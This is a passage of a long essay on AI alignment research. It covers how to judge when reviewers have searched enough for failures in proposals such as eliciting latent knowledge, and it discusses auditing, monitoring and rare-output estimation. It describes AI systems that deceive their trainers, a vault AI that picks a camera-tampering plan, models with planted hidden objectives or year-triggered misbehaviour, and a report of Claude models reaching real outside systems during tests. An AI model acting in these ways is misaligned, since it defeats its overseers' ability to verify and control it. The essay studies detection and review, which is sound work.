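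ARC also said that some entries contained counterexamples new to it, so its own list was incomplete even for a problem it had chosen and studied closely.

Christiano has a more general reason for hope. He thinks engineers who work on a machine for long enough learn either how to improve it or what fundamental limits prevent them, much as mathematicians tend to solve a problem or find out why they can't. But engineers discover many failures by building machines and watching them break, while breakers working on paper have to imagine every failure.

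### What an empty search is worth

Suppose a proposal is precise, and many people have tried and failed to break it. Philosophers have studied a similar situation in physics. String theory makes its characteristic predictions at energies far beyond the reach of current experiments, yet some physicists trust it partly because a long search has turned up no good alternative. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) asked whether a failed search can support a theory.

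Dawid and colleagues argue that if scientists look hard for an alternative to a theory and find none, it becomes more likely that few alternatives exist. If few exist, it is more likely that scientists have already found a theory whose predictions are correct. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, the failed search must then raise the probability of the theory. One assumption is that having more alternatives never makes a failed search more likely. The result holds even for someone who suspects that there are infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it.

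The argument is simpler for alignment proposals. Let *Y* be the number of plausible failures a proposal has. The proposal is sound exactly when *Y* = 0, so the argument doesn't need the second step, from a small number of alternatives to a correct theory. If breakers had any chance of finding a failure that existed, a search that finds none makes *Y* = 0 more likely. Only someone already certain that the proposal had a failure could learn nothing from that result.

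This also avoids an objection to the original argument. *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, a short reply, argues that the proof can't convince an empiricist who doesn't already accept that something other than empirical evidence can confirm a theory. In builder-breaker research, an unsuccessful search for a failure directly tests the claim that none exists, much as searching a house tests the claim that nobody is inside.

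How *much* an empty search should raise the probability is a separate question. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, derives a formula for rival theories that works equally well for failures. If *p* is the probability that no failure exists before the search, and *s* is the chance that the search would find a failure if there were one, then

P(no failure, given an empty search) = 1 / [1 + (1 − *s*)(1/*p* − 1)].

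A thorough search can make up for a low starting probability. In Dellsén's example, *p* is 20% and *s* is 90%, which gives a final probability of about 71%.

The same calculation can be done in whole numbers, using invented figures. Suppose that of 1,000 proposals, 300 are sound and 700 have a failure. A search that finds existing failures 80% of the time exposes 560 of the faulty proposals and misses 140. Of the 440 proposals that still look sound, 300 are, or about 68%.

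| Searches that found nothing | Sound proposals | Faulty proposals left | Chance that a surviving proposal is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| One search that catches 80% | 300 | 140 | 68% |
| The same, plus an independent search that catches 80% | 300 | 28 | 91% |
| The same as the second row, plus a search that catches 10% of what the first missed | 300 | 126 | 70% |

The last two rows differ only in how well the new breakers find what the old ones missed. If both teams have read the same papers and think the same way, the new breakers will mostly miss the same failures, and their work will add two percentage points instead of 23. A second team is therefore worth far more if it has a different background from the first.

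This calculation can also account for Stanford's worry. Suppose 100 of the 700 faulty proposals fail only in ways that nobody can yet imagine. No search will expose them, so the probability can't rise above 300/400, or 75%, however many teams try.

### Weak breakers and false alarms

Dawid and colleagues point out that a search may also come up empty because the problem is too hard for the people searching. The same evidence can make both explanations more likely. Suppose the breakers are equally likely to be experts, who find every failure, or beginners, who find 60% of them. On average they find 80%, so an empty search again raises the chance that the proposal is sound from 30% to 68%. But it also raises the chance that the breakers are beginners from 50% to about 66%, because only beginners miss failures.

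If the same breakers make a second attempt and again find nothing, the chance that the proposal is sound rises to about 84%, not 91%. Every faulty proposal that survived the first attempt had beginners as its breakers, and beginners miss 40% of failures on each attempt. One way to check for this problem is to give breakers some proposals with known failures and count how many they find. But this only tests them on failures somebody has already thought of, so it can't reveal a blind spot that everyone shares.

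Dellsén's formula also assumes that nobody finds a failure that isn't there. This is true by definition in his argument, but breakers can mistakenly accept an incoherent failure story. Suppose they wrongly reject half of the sound proposals and still catch 80% of the faulty ones. Then 150 sound proposals and 140 faulty ones survive, and passing raises the chance of soundness only to about 52%. If the breakers reject 80% of proposals whether or not they are sound, a proposal that passes is still only 30% likely to be sound, the same as before they examined it.

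### Choosing realistic numbers

The starting figure of 30% also needs support. The philosopher Tushar Menon argued that a failed search for alternatives matters much only if someone "gerrymanders" the starting probabilities, or tunes them implausibly. In *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, Dawid replied that the necessary probabilities are plausible in a successful research field. His reply may work for theoretical physics, but alignment research doesn't yet have a comparable record of success.

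Dawid and colleagues suggest basing the starting probability on how similar theories have fared. If a research programme has repeatedly made correct predictions, its next theory probably has few serious rivals. ELK proposals have a discouraging record, so if a new proposal resembles the earlier ones, 30% is probably too high. If the starting probability is 5%, finding no failure in a search that would catch 80% of them raises it only to about 21%. A builder who wants to start higher should explain what makes the new proposal different.

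For the search's chance of success, Dellsén lists four things that indicate how likely scientists are to have found a rival theory if one exists:

- **The subject.** People have more trouble thinking of alternatives when a subject is complicated or far from everyday experience.
- **Openness.** Scientists who rely on an accepted theory may have little reason to look for another.
- **The community.** A large and skilled group is more likely to find an alternative than a small one.
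- **Time.** A theory that people have used and examined for longer has had more chances to fail.

Dellsén uses this list to answer Stanford. If today's scientists are much more likely than their predecessors to find a serious rival, then their predecessors' failures to find one are weak evidence about today's theories. He compares relying on those failures to predicting rain because it rained for the past three days, even though the barometer has risen since. His reply seems good for theories that many thousands of people have examined for decades.

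Builder-breaker research does well on only one item in the list, openness, because it rewards people for attacking proposals, including their own. Its subject is the thinking of AIs that may use concepts people lack, its community is small, and a new proposal would have had little time to fail. On these three counts, alignment researchers look more like the scientists in Stanford's examples than the ones Dellsén defends. Finding no failures would still count in a proposal's favour, but 80% would be an optimistic guess at the share of failures the breakers would find.

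### The dispute over unknown unknowns

In 2022, Christiano debated a version of this problem with John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. They were discussing the "sharp left turn", Nate Soares's idea that an AI's abilities might suddenly extend to many new areas while its alignment did not. Christiano had recommended finding the hardest difficulties people can describe concretely and trying to solve them. Wentworth replied that this assumes describing the problem well isn't itself the hard part. He also thought this approach would systematically produce strategies that ignore unknown unknowns, which he called the opposite of a security mindset.

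Wentworth still wanted researchers to aim for precision. He thought that intuitively similar obstacles soon appear in many strategies, and that researchers should then look for a general description of what those obstacles have in common. A description based on one concrete failure of one strategy may be too narrow to apply to anything else. Once researchers have a sense of where the main obstacle is, Wentworth would mostly dismiss strategies that don't address it, even before anyone can state it exactly. He compared waiting for a formal statement to claiming to have no idea whether an updated covid vaccine works until a large clinical trial has finished.

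Christiano answered that a difficulty can be concrete without being formal, as long as people can give examples of it, show where it would appear in a plan, and change their minds if it doesn't appear there. He thought concrete stories already covered the main reasons to expect existing methods to fail, such as AIs that deceive their trainers and AIs whose concepts don't match human ones. He also thought that if a deeper problem lay behind these stories, working on particular cases would be a good way to understand it.

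Christiano illustrated this with an imaginary cryptographer who worries about man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone secretly intercepts the messages between two people and poses as each of them to the other. The cryptographer wants to prevent these attacks by distributing keys in a better way, so that each person can check whose key they are using. A sceptic objects that the real difficulty is that security is hard, and that work on known attacks overlooks the unknown ones. Christiano thought the cryptographer was right to carry on, and said that people with a good security mindset spend most of their time on concrete risks. He admitted that his sceptic wasn't a fair summary of Wentworth's view.

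The example is a good defence of how Christiano chooses what to work on, since a sceptic who says only that "security is hard" gives the cryptographer nothing to fix. But it doesn't help much with the stopping rule. Christiano agreed that better key distribution wouldn't make the internet secure, and a cryptographer who had blocked every attack on her list would still have to ask which attacks she had missed. Wentworth's objection is a weak reason to stop fixing known failures, but a much stronger reason to be careful about concluding that a proposal works once no known failures remain.

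The two also disagreed about what should count as evidence of a hidden problem. Christiano wanted examples, ideally of strategies that avoid all the known difficulties and still fail. He didn't think anyone had such examples for the sharp left turn, because existing strategies fail for more basic reasons. That is true, but we would expect the same if early failures hide later ones. He agreed that his method would have a problem if someone gave a good argument that plans will fail, even without a concrete story of how. He said he was keen to hear such an argument but hadn't found any persuasive.

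Wentworth would accept less, because he counts a pattern that keeps recurring across strategies as evidence even if nobody can yet define it. Another participant worried that researchers could then spend unlimited time trying to define a problem that doesn't exist. Wentworth replied that they would have two chances to notice, first if they found no pattern and again if the pattern didn't hold up when they tried to formalize it. He argued that his approach uses all of Christiano's evidence and some more. This is an advantage only if people's sense of a pattern is fairly reliable, and Wentworth himself described human pattern-matching as notoriously unreliable.

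Christiano and Wentworth would probably also interpret a search that finds no failure story differently. Christiano told Shimi that he would look for a reason why nobody can think of one. Wentworth would presumably first ask whether the proposal deals with the obstacle that defeated its predecessors. If it survived only by avoiding the particular ways they failed, he would have little reason to trust it.

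The Alignment Research Center's newer work on estimation could make safety depend less on what breakers can imagine. One researcher there hopes to estimate a model's chance of catastrophic failure without ever having seen it fail. If this worked, the estimate could account for failures that nobody had described, but only for the kinds of input it covered.

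## Stopping after a fixed amount of review

Breakers on a real project will often run out of time while they still have ideas to try. The Alignment Research Center's contest had a closing date, and a company that wants to release a model next month needs a verdict by then. Reviewers can follow a budget rule and stop once they have spent a set number of hours or dollars, or once a set number of people have reviewed the proposal. They can also follow a dry-spell rule and stop after a set period with no new findings.

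### What each rule lets people claim

Setting a fixed review budget lets breakers make a claim that an outsider can check, for example that six people each spent 200 hours on a proposal and found no failure. This is more modest than the claim available to breakers who stop because they have no ideas left, who can say that they know of no plausible failure and of nowhere else to look. But an outsider can't tell from that claim whether they gave up after a week or a year. A budget also partly answers the objection that the builder-breaker game is open-ended, because a stubborn breaker can't extend the review forever. However, breakers may still have untested ideas when their time runs out. A careful report would list these, since finding no failure means much less if ten ideas remain untested.

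A period without new findings is evidence of how often they arrive. Suppose reviewers decide in advance to search for 30 more days, and they find nothing. If findings arrive at random and at a steady rate, that rate is probably no higher than 3/30 per day, or one every ten days, because at any higher rate, 30 days without a finding would happen less than 5% of the time.

This reasoning fails if the reviewers keep going until they have had several weeks in a row without finding a failure. Suppose a proposal has an endless supply of failures, and the team finds at least one in 30% of weeks. The chance of finding none in the next four weeks is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so a team that waits for four such weeks in a row will eventually get them. On average it will stop after between ten and eleven weeks, with as many failures left as when it started. A team with a fixed budget can't choose to stop when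 its results look good.

Software engineers face the same decision when they inspect documents or code for defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) describes companies that compare the number of defects found with their historical average. An unusually low count could mean that the document is good or that the inspection was poor. If a company sets a minimum number of findings to rule out poor inspections, inspectors may be tempted to find just enough to meet it.

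### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Engineers estimate how many flaws reviewers have missed with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many animals they haven't caught. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many in a second catch have marks. If most do, the population is probably small. Engineers treat two reviewers' lists of flaws as the two catches, so a flaw on both lists counts as a recapture.

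Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws in a proposal, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12. If she finds half of all flaws, her 10 are half of the total, so

estimated total = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20,

and 4 flaws remain unseen. A version by the statistician Chapman, which corrects for small samples, gives (13 × 11) / 7 − 1 ≈ 19.4 in all, or about 3.4 unseen.

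The result depends heavily on the overlap, as these figures for the same two reviewers show:

| Flaws on both lists | Different flaws found | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 40 | 21 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 9 | 13 | 13.3 | 0.3 |

Somebody therefore has to decide carefully whether two reviewers have found the same flaw. In the inspections that Briand and colleagues analysed, two people removed duplicates from the lists. This would be harder for failure stories. ARC struggled to decide whether counterexamples with "identical structure" were one counterexample or several. If a judge decided that three of the six matches above were pairs of different flaws, the estimate would rise from 20 flaws to 40.

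Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on inspections at a NASA centre, where six to eight professionals had read each document. Each document had 15 to 29 known defects, so the researchers could compare the estimates with those counts. The estimates were mostly too low, and with fewer than four inspectors none of the versions was accurate enough. The "4 unseen" in the example is therefore rough and probably optimistic.

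A rough estimate of how many defects a document contains is often good enough for a software company. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) gives the example of a document with 30 defects, of which an inspection finds 20. The company wants its inspections to find at least 57% of defects, roughly the average for inspections. If it estimates the total at 24 instead of 30, it believes it has found 83% when it has really found 67%. The error does no harm, because the company would pass the document at either figure.

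Builder-breaker research has much less room for error, because a single plausible failure defeats a proposal. An estimate would have to distinguish one remaining failure from none. A team also can't calculate one for a proposal with no known failures, because both lists are empty and the formula becomes 0/0. Capture-recapture is more useful earlier, when a team can apply it to a draft with many flaws to learn how much its reviewers tend to miss. The team can then take that into account when the reviewers later find nothing.

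The same method can improve a dry-spell rule. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes a system that predicts the total number of bugs by treating each batch of reports from a crowd of testers as another catch. A manager can then consider the estimated share of bugs found as well as how long the testers have gone without reporting one.

### When no trial fails

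Engineers use a different calculation when they test a system many times and it never fails. If the system fails in a share *p* of cases, and the tests are independent random samples of those cases, the chance of 300 tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

If 300 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. For large numbers of trials, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of trials, so a bound of one in a million requires about three million trials without a failure.

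AI companies can run far more than 300 trials. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, OpenAI reported in June 2026 that it had simulated about 1.3 million conversations to predict how a model would behave after release. The method could not measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If users exchanged a billion messages with the model, a failure at that rate would happen about 5,000 times. Whether this is acceptable depends on the type of failure, since 5,000 rude replies would be a nuisance but even one theft from the SmartVault would be a disaster for its owner.

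### Similar reviewers and hostile cases

Capture-recapture treats a large overlap as a sign that few flaws remain. But two reviewers will also overlap heavily if they trained together, read the same papers or talked during the review. In the last row of the table, such reviewers would report that they had found almost everything. Reviewers who specialize in different kinds of flaw rarely find the same ones, so their estimate is too high.

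Some flaws are also harder to find than others. One of El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulated documents has 20 easy defects and 10 hard ones. Two equally good inspectors each have a 72% chance of finding any given easy defect and an 8% chance of finding any given hard one. On average, each finds about 15 defects, and about 10 of these are the same. The simple formula then gives a total of about 22. The inspectors have found about 20, so they appear to have missed 2 defects when they have missed 10. A company that wanted to find at least 70% of defects would wrongly pass this document.

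In the extreme case, nobody can find the hard flaws. If the proposal in the first example had 30 more flaws that neither reviewer could recognize, the two reviewers' lists would not change, and the estimate would still be 20.

Random trials have a similar weakness. If someone writes 300 test questions as variations on ten themes, and the system handles each theme consistently, the test amounts to ten trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) instead of 1%.

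An adversary causes a more basic problem because the cases it chooses aren't random. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the SmartVault's possible plans tampers with the camera in a way that people can't detect and that makes the predicted video look perfect. A test of 300 random plans has a 97% chance of missing all of these. But if the AI that runs the vault searches 100,000 plans for the best-looking video, it will almost certainly find one that tampers, and may well choose it. So the 1% bound, which is correct for random plans, is nearly useless for judging the plan the AI selects.

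Repairing 16 of 20 flaws makes a random accident less likely, but it may not slow down an adversary who can find any of the four that the review missed.

### What happened to SIKE

Cryptographers expect adversaries, so they let the public attack a proposed scheme for years before anyone relies on it. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for encryption and signature schemes that would resist quantum computers. Teams submitted their designs publicly, anyone could try to break them, and NIST narrowed the field in rounds. The rounds limit how much review happens before NIST chooses a standard, but people keep attacking the schemes afterwards.

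One candidate was SIKE, which used a 2011 method for exchanging secret keys. Two people each follow a secret path from one elliptic curve to another. Each also publishes where their path sends certain points, so that the two paths fit together. SIKE survived three rounds, and in early July 2022 NIST chose other schemes for its first standards but kept SIKE for further study.

Less than a month later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that used the extra points to recover the secret path. It broke the smallest proposed version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, before the scheme existed. Researchers had known for years that the extra points might be a weakness, and one had already used them to attack unusual variants of the method.

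Even on an optimistic calculation, eleven years without a break, from 2011 to 2022, wouldn't have justified much confidence in SIKE. If each year counts as an independent trial, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a break in any one year is 1 − 0.05^(1/11), or about 24%. Many experts worked on the problem each year, which is a reason to trust the scheme more than this bound alone would justify. But they all missed the same connection to an older branch of mathematics, so adding more experts with the same training might not have helped.

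Breaking SIKE did little damage to the competition because NIST had not standardized the scheme and had others ready. Alignment researchers have no comparable set of surviving proposals to fall back on. They also can't settle disputes as cleanly. Anyone could run Castryck and Decru's program and see that it recovered the key, but a researcher with a counterexample to an ELK proposal has to persuade a judge that it works.

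### Planted flaws

Reviewers can estimate how many flaws they miss if someone plants flaws for them to find. Briand and colleagues trace this idea in software testing to Mills, who proposed it in 1972. Suppose an organizer plants 10 flaws, and the reviewers find 8 of them along with 12 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found 80% of the real flaws, so there are 15 in all and 3 left to find.

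Marks and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to AI in a blind auditing game, in which teams had limited time to look for an objective that the researchers had planted in a language model. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can check whether a given amount of time is enough to find it. When a team fails to find it in that time, outsiders also learn that an audit can find nothing even though the model has a hidden objective.

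The estimate's weak point is its assumption that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. Briand and colleagues cite software reliability researchers who consider planted defects much easier to find. If reviewers in the example were only half as likely to find a real flaw as a planted one, they would have found 40% of the real flaws, and 18 would remain instead of 3. Likewise, an objective deliberately trained into a model may be easier to recognize than one that developed unintentionally.

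### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviews of AI companies now test what people can claim after limited work. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic finished a report on the risks from its models. Two months later METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight" and say they relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

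METR thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of their safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This doubt matters as much as the verdict, because finding no problem is weak evidence if the search could easily have missed one.

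METR (2026) used reasoning like capture-recapture in its March review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. The reviewers knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, so they suspected there was more. They had no formula, but they relied on the same inference, that flaws found by one search and missed by another suggest both have missed others. METR's confidence that the risk was low rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. This is a dry-spell argument, which works better for failures that happen in ordinary use than for ones that need a rare opportunity.

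Giving reviewers more access doesn't always lead to a simpler answer. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR explained in the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can therefore see the verdict and the terms of the review but can't reproduce the judgment.

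Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the ELK report, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing AI companies. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies don't yet make standardized claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to take control. If she is right, a larger review budget will allow more work, but reviewers will still need a way to decide what would count as a failure.

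### When reviewers cost four dollars an hour

AI systems now do some of the builder's work for very little money. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Opus 4.8 to build AI researchers that look for ways to reduce known failures, such as deception, in other language models. Five worked on each failure and stopped after 48 hours or when their scores levelled off, which combines a budget rule with a dry-spell rule. Each cost about $4 an hour, not counting the hardware for training, while the study's human researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five AI researchers for 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, which would pay one human researcher for less than a working day.

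The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. This comparison favours the AI researchers, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The AI score was also the best of about 150 noisy ones, so luck probably inflated it.

A fixed amount of review is less reassuring when builders can easily produce many proposals. Suppose a review catches 95% of faulty proposals. A single faulty proposal from a human team has a 5% chance of passing, but if AI builders submit 150 faulty proposals, seven or eight will pass on average, and the builders can present those as successes. Reviewers would need to know how many proposals came before the current one, and to re-examine those that passed using a method the builders hadn't used.

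Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks can measure, and contrast them with eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), where success is hard to judge. Their experiment used a benchmark in place of a breaker. In the ELK game, an AI breaker could suggest thousands of counterexamples for a few dollars, but somebody would still have to decide which were plausible. Until people can trust an AI to decide that too, the judge's time will limit the review more than the breaker's.

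Extra AI reviewers may also think alike. Chen and colleagues found that the variety of their AI researchers' ideas stayed roughly flat, declining slightly, even as scores improved. But variety can be improved. Under a rule that accepted only methods another AI judged novel enough, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for one failure and from 42 to 66 for another, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. A team that buys a thousand hours of AI review could do something similar, such as rejecting counterexamples that resemble ones already on the list.

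Cheap reviewers have already made it affordable for a company to search large numbers of existing records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' real systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and identified three cases. It discovered only later, while gathering material to share with METR, that it had left a set of transcripts out of the search, and that set contained the fourth case.

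Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known cases again and no others as severe. The known cases test the search as planted flaws would. If the search missed half of such cases, it would have found all four only 1 time in 16. But all four came from tests by the same outside partner, so they may have been unusually similar, and finding them again is weaker evidence that the search would catch other kinds of cases.

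Reading nearly everything removes much of the uncertainty of a small sample, but a search can still miss whatever its first pass doesn't flag. The earlier scan missed the fourth case because it was outside the 141,000 transcripts searched, so spending more hours on those transcripts would not have helped.

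## Counting the reduction of a problem as partial success

After a proposal fails, researchers can still make progress by replacing the problem with one they have a better chance of solving. They usually do this with a reduction, which shows that solving the new problem would be enough to solve the original. For example, finding the median of a list of numbers reduces to sorting, because anyone who can sort the list can then take the middle number.

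A correct reduction can still be a bad move. Sorting a long list takes more work than finding its median has to, so someone who wanted only the median has taken on a harder problem. In alignment research, a reduction is progress if it meets three conditions:

1. A solution to the new problem really gives a solution to the old one, at a cost developers can afford.
2. The new problem is smaller or more precise, so people can attack it more easily.
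3. The main difficulty hasn't moved into a step that nobody has examined.

Suppose a builder proposes a checker that recognizes and blocks every dangerous plan the SmartVault's AI comes up with. A perfect checker would keep the diamond safe. But building one still requires solving the hard part of the original problem, telling a real diamond from a convincing fake, even though it sounds like a smaller task than aligning the AI.

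### Low stakes and high stakes

Researchers can also split a problem into parts, even though solving any one part isn't enough. Christiano's essay *Low stakes alignment* considers only situations where a few decisions can't matter much, although many bad ones together could. An AI that answers customers' emails roughly fits this description, because its developers can notice bad answers and retrain it before the damage adds up. The SmartVault doesn't fit, because one bad plan can lose the diamond. Preventing such sudden failures is the other part of the problem, high-stakes alignment.

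Christiano argues that researchers who solve a good subproblem have made progress, and that those who get stuck on it would probably have got stuck anyway. He calls the low-stakes case "definitely not harder than the original". He is right, because a method that aligned AI everywhere would also align it where the stakes are low. But his argument doesn't apply to every replacement problem, because some are only one possible way to solve the original, and researchers who get stuck on one of these may still be able to solve it another way.

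The builder may assume low stakes only for the task the AI faces. If the training method creates high stakes of its own, for instance by giving the AI access to the computer that records its rewards, the builder still has to deal with them. Otherwise, the split would hide a difficulty.

### From alignment to ontology identification

*A bird's eye view of ARC's research* presents the Alignment Research Center's work as a diagram of problems joined by arrows. An arrow means only that solving one problem "should help" solve another, which is weaker than a reduction. In some places ARC needs to solve all the subproblems, and in others any one would do, so the value of solving one subproblem depends on whether ARC also needs the others. If two independent subproblems each have a 50% chance of being solved, the chance of success is 25% when ARC needs both and 75% when it needs only one.

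Alignment itself is at the top of the diagram, and ELK and "alignment robustness" are below it. Alignment robustness, which is close to high-stakes alignment, means that an AI stays aligned on inputs unlike those it saw in training. With ELK, developers could reward an AI according to what it knows about a plan as well as what the cameras show. This is a good argument that ELK would be useful, but it doesn't establish that ELK and robustness together would be enough for alignment.

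The ELK team then narrowed the problem to questions with unambiguous answers. They don't need to understand most of what an AI is thinking if the AI honestly answers the questions that determine how good a plan's consequences are. The Alignment Research Center wants AI systems that "protect humans and maximize option value", which means keeping people's future choices open. If people who know they are safe and still in control can leave harder questions for later, narrow ELK is a smaller problem whose solution would still give developers most of what they wanted. A breaker would look for a plan that does serious harm while every narrow answer stays reassuring, perhaps by slowly changing what people want.

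Christiano and colleagues narrowed the problem again to ontology identification. This is only part of narrow ELK, and they couldn't say how large a part, so it was unclear how much progress a solution would have been.

### Soares's objection

Soares argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) that the ELK plan avoids the main problem, the "sharp left turn" in which an AI's abilities outrun its alignment. He presented his objections as dialogues with imaginary versions of other researchers and warned that he might be misrepresenting them.

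In his version of the plan, developers train a reporter alongside the AI, use it to notice when the AI starts to consider deception, and train that behaviour away. He saw three problems:

- The AI's new abilities might not come from gradient descent, much as people's technology accumulated in their culture and not in their genes. Developers might then be unable to correct the AI quickly by more training.
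- The AI's concepts might suddenly become unreadable. Soares imagines someone who scans animals' brains throughout evolution and learns to decode their vision, but whose tools fail when one species starts doing abstract mathematics.
- If the reporter does keep up, it must be very capable itself, and developers have to keep it honest through the same sudden change.

Soares concluded that the plan was "mostly just assuming its way out from under the hard problem". In the same essay he argued that directing an AI towards truth is harder than directing it towards making diamonds. A diamond is carbon atoms in a particular lattice, whereas truthfulness depends on what the operators believe and on which translations of foreign concepts count as manipulation. If he is right, building an honest reporter is not a smaller problem than building an aligned AI.

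Christiano replied with four ways an AI might gain abilities outside gradient descent. It might search for good policies internally, reason about how to think better, or use new algorithms with problems of their own. Patterns of thought that gain influence might also spread inside it, as in natural selection. He considered some of these real problems but didn't think any of them ruled out ARC's approach.

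If the AI searches internally, for example, the outer training has to reward it for aligning that search, and an aligned search has to be almost as easy to learn as an unaligned one. Christiano tentatively thought that a successful approach to ontology identification would meet the first requirement. He said the second was hard to discuss before anyone had a more definite method. He also hoped that an AI that had been aligned so far would try to stay aligned when it invented new ways of thinking, though he admitted it could fail.

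Christiano deals with changing concepts by considering one step of gradient descent at a time. He supposes the reporter is honest before the step and asks how to find an honest one after it. He wanted Soares to describe the computation the AI would be running, so they could check whether the reporter would fail. When he tried this himself, he couldn't see a concrete failure that defeated the approach, and he found Soares's account too vague to provide one.

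Christiano thought the worry about unreadable concepts might amount to saying that ELK is too hard to solve. This seems right, and the worry about keeping a capable reporter honest is similar. Neither worry shows that the reduction is unsound, because a solution to a hard problem can still be enough to solve another. The worry about abilities from outside gradient descent is more serious for the reduction. A reporter that keeps up only with gradient descent could be honest about everything training taught the AI but still miss what the AI learned afterwards. Soares didn't show that this would happen, but Christiano's answer depends partly on the hope that an aligned AI would keep itself aligned.

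In another reply, someone working on ELK said that the team didn't intend ELK to solve the sharp left turn. ELK was supposed to help developers choose the right training objective, and they would need something else to make good behaviour carry over to new situations. On this view, ARC needs both ELK and alignment robustness.

### From ELK to explanations

By late 2022, ARC hoped to solve ELK by explaining why a network behaves as it does. The explanations would be heuristic arguments, which a computer could find and use even if no person understood them. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided this plan into three challenges: defining an explanation mathematically, finding specific enough explanations of important behaviours, and checking whether a particular case happened *because of* a given explanation. ARC expected significant progress within six months but had no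 simple reason to think finding the explanations was feasible, so it said it thought the main difficulty now lay in this second challenge.

One use for explanations is mechanistic anomaly detection, in which a monitor raises an alarm when a diamond appears on camera for an unusual reason. The other is low probability estimation. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define it as follows. Given a model M, a distribution D of inputs and a target output *t*, estimate

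P(M(*x*) = *t*) for an input *x* drawn from D.

If *t* is a catastrophic action, developers could train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. In a talk on low probability estimation, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests on ordinary inputs from an earlier year might never trigger the bad behaviour.

Estimating the probability that a model misbehaves doesn't require finding an input that makes it misbehave. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a cryptographic hash of its input (a scrambled 100-bit summary) equals one particular value. Finding such an input could be infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. This estimation problem is much more precise than ELK. In ARC's experiments on small language models, a method inspired by heuristic explanations did better than sampling inputs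 but worse than searching for inputs that produce the rare output.

### Whether the explanations exist

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he doubted that its plan could work. In three posts that begin with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), he examined the plan step by step. ARC recommended the series to readers who wanted to understand the objections. Matolcsi gave the ambitious version of the plan roughly a 0% chance of success, and he believed his former colleagues gave it 10–20%. He also warned that he had never fully understood Christiano's view.

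The plan depends on the no-coincidence principle, the belief that every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation not much longer than the statement itself. For example, there is a short heuristic argument that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, although a proof may be very long. Matolcsi thought the principle might be true but doubted it. He and his colleagues had found no simple explanation for the Hadamard conjecture, a short statement about grids of 1s and −1s that mathematicians overwhelmingly expected to be true. ARC was therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture either was false or had a simple explanation nobody had found.

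Matolcsi worried more about facts that a network learns from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, which nothing inside the model can explain. ARC therefore has to accept some facts without explanation. But if it also accepted "the model behaves nicely when asked to" without explanation, it could miss deception. Matolcsi saw no clear way to separate the two cases.

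A researcher who had returned to ARC answered him in 2026. ARC had previously expected to leave some facts about pure computation unexplained, such as how much a queen is worth in chess. It now aims to explain all of these and leave only facts about the data unexplained, preferably simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" takes very few parameters to store, whereas "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. This is a plausible way to separate the cases, but the researcher said ARC could not test it until it could explain networks in purely computational settings.

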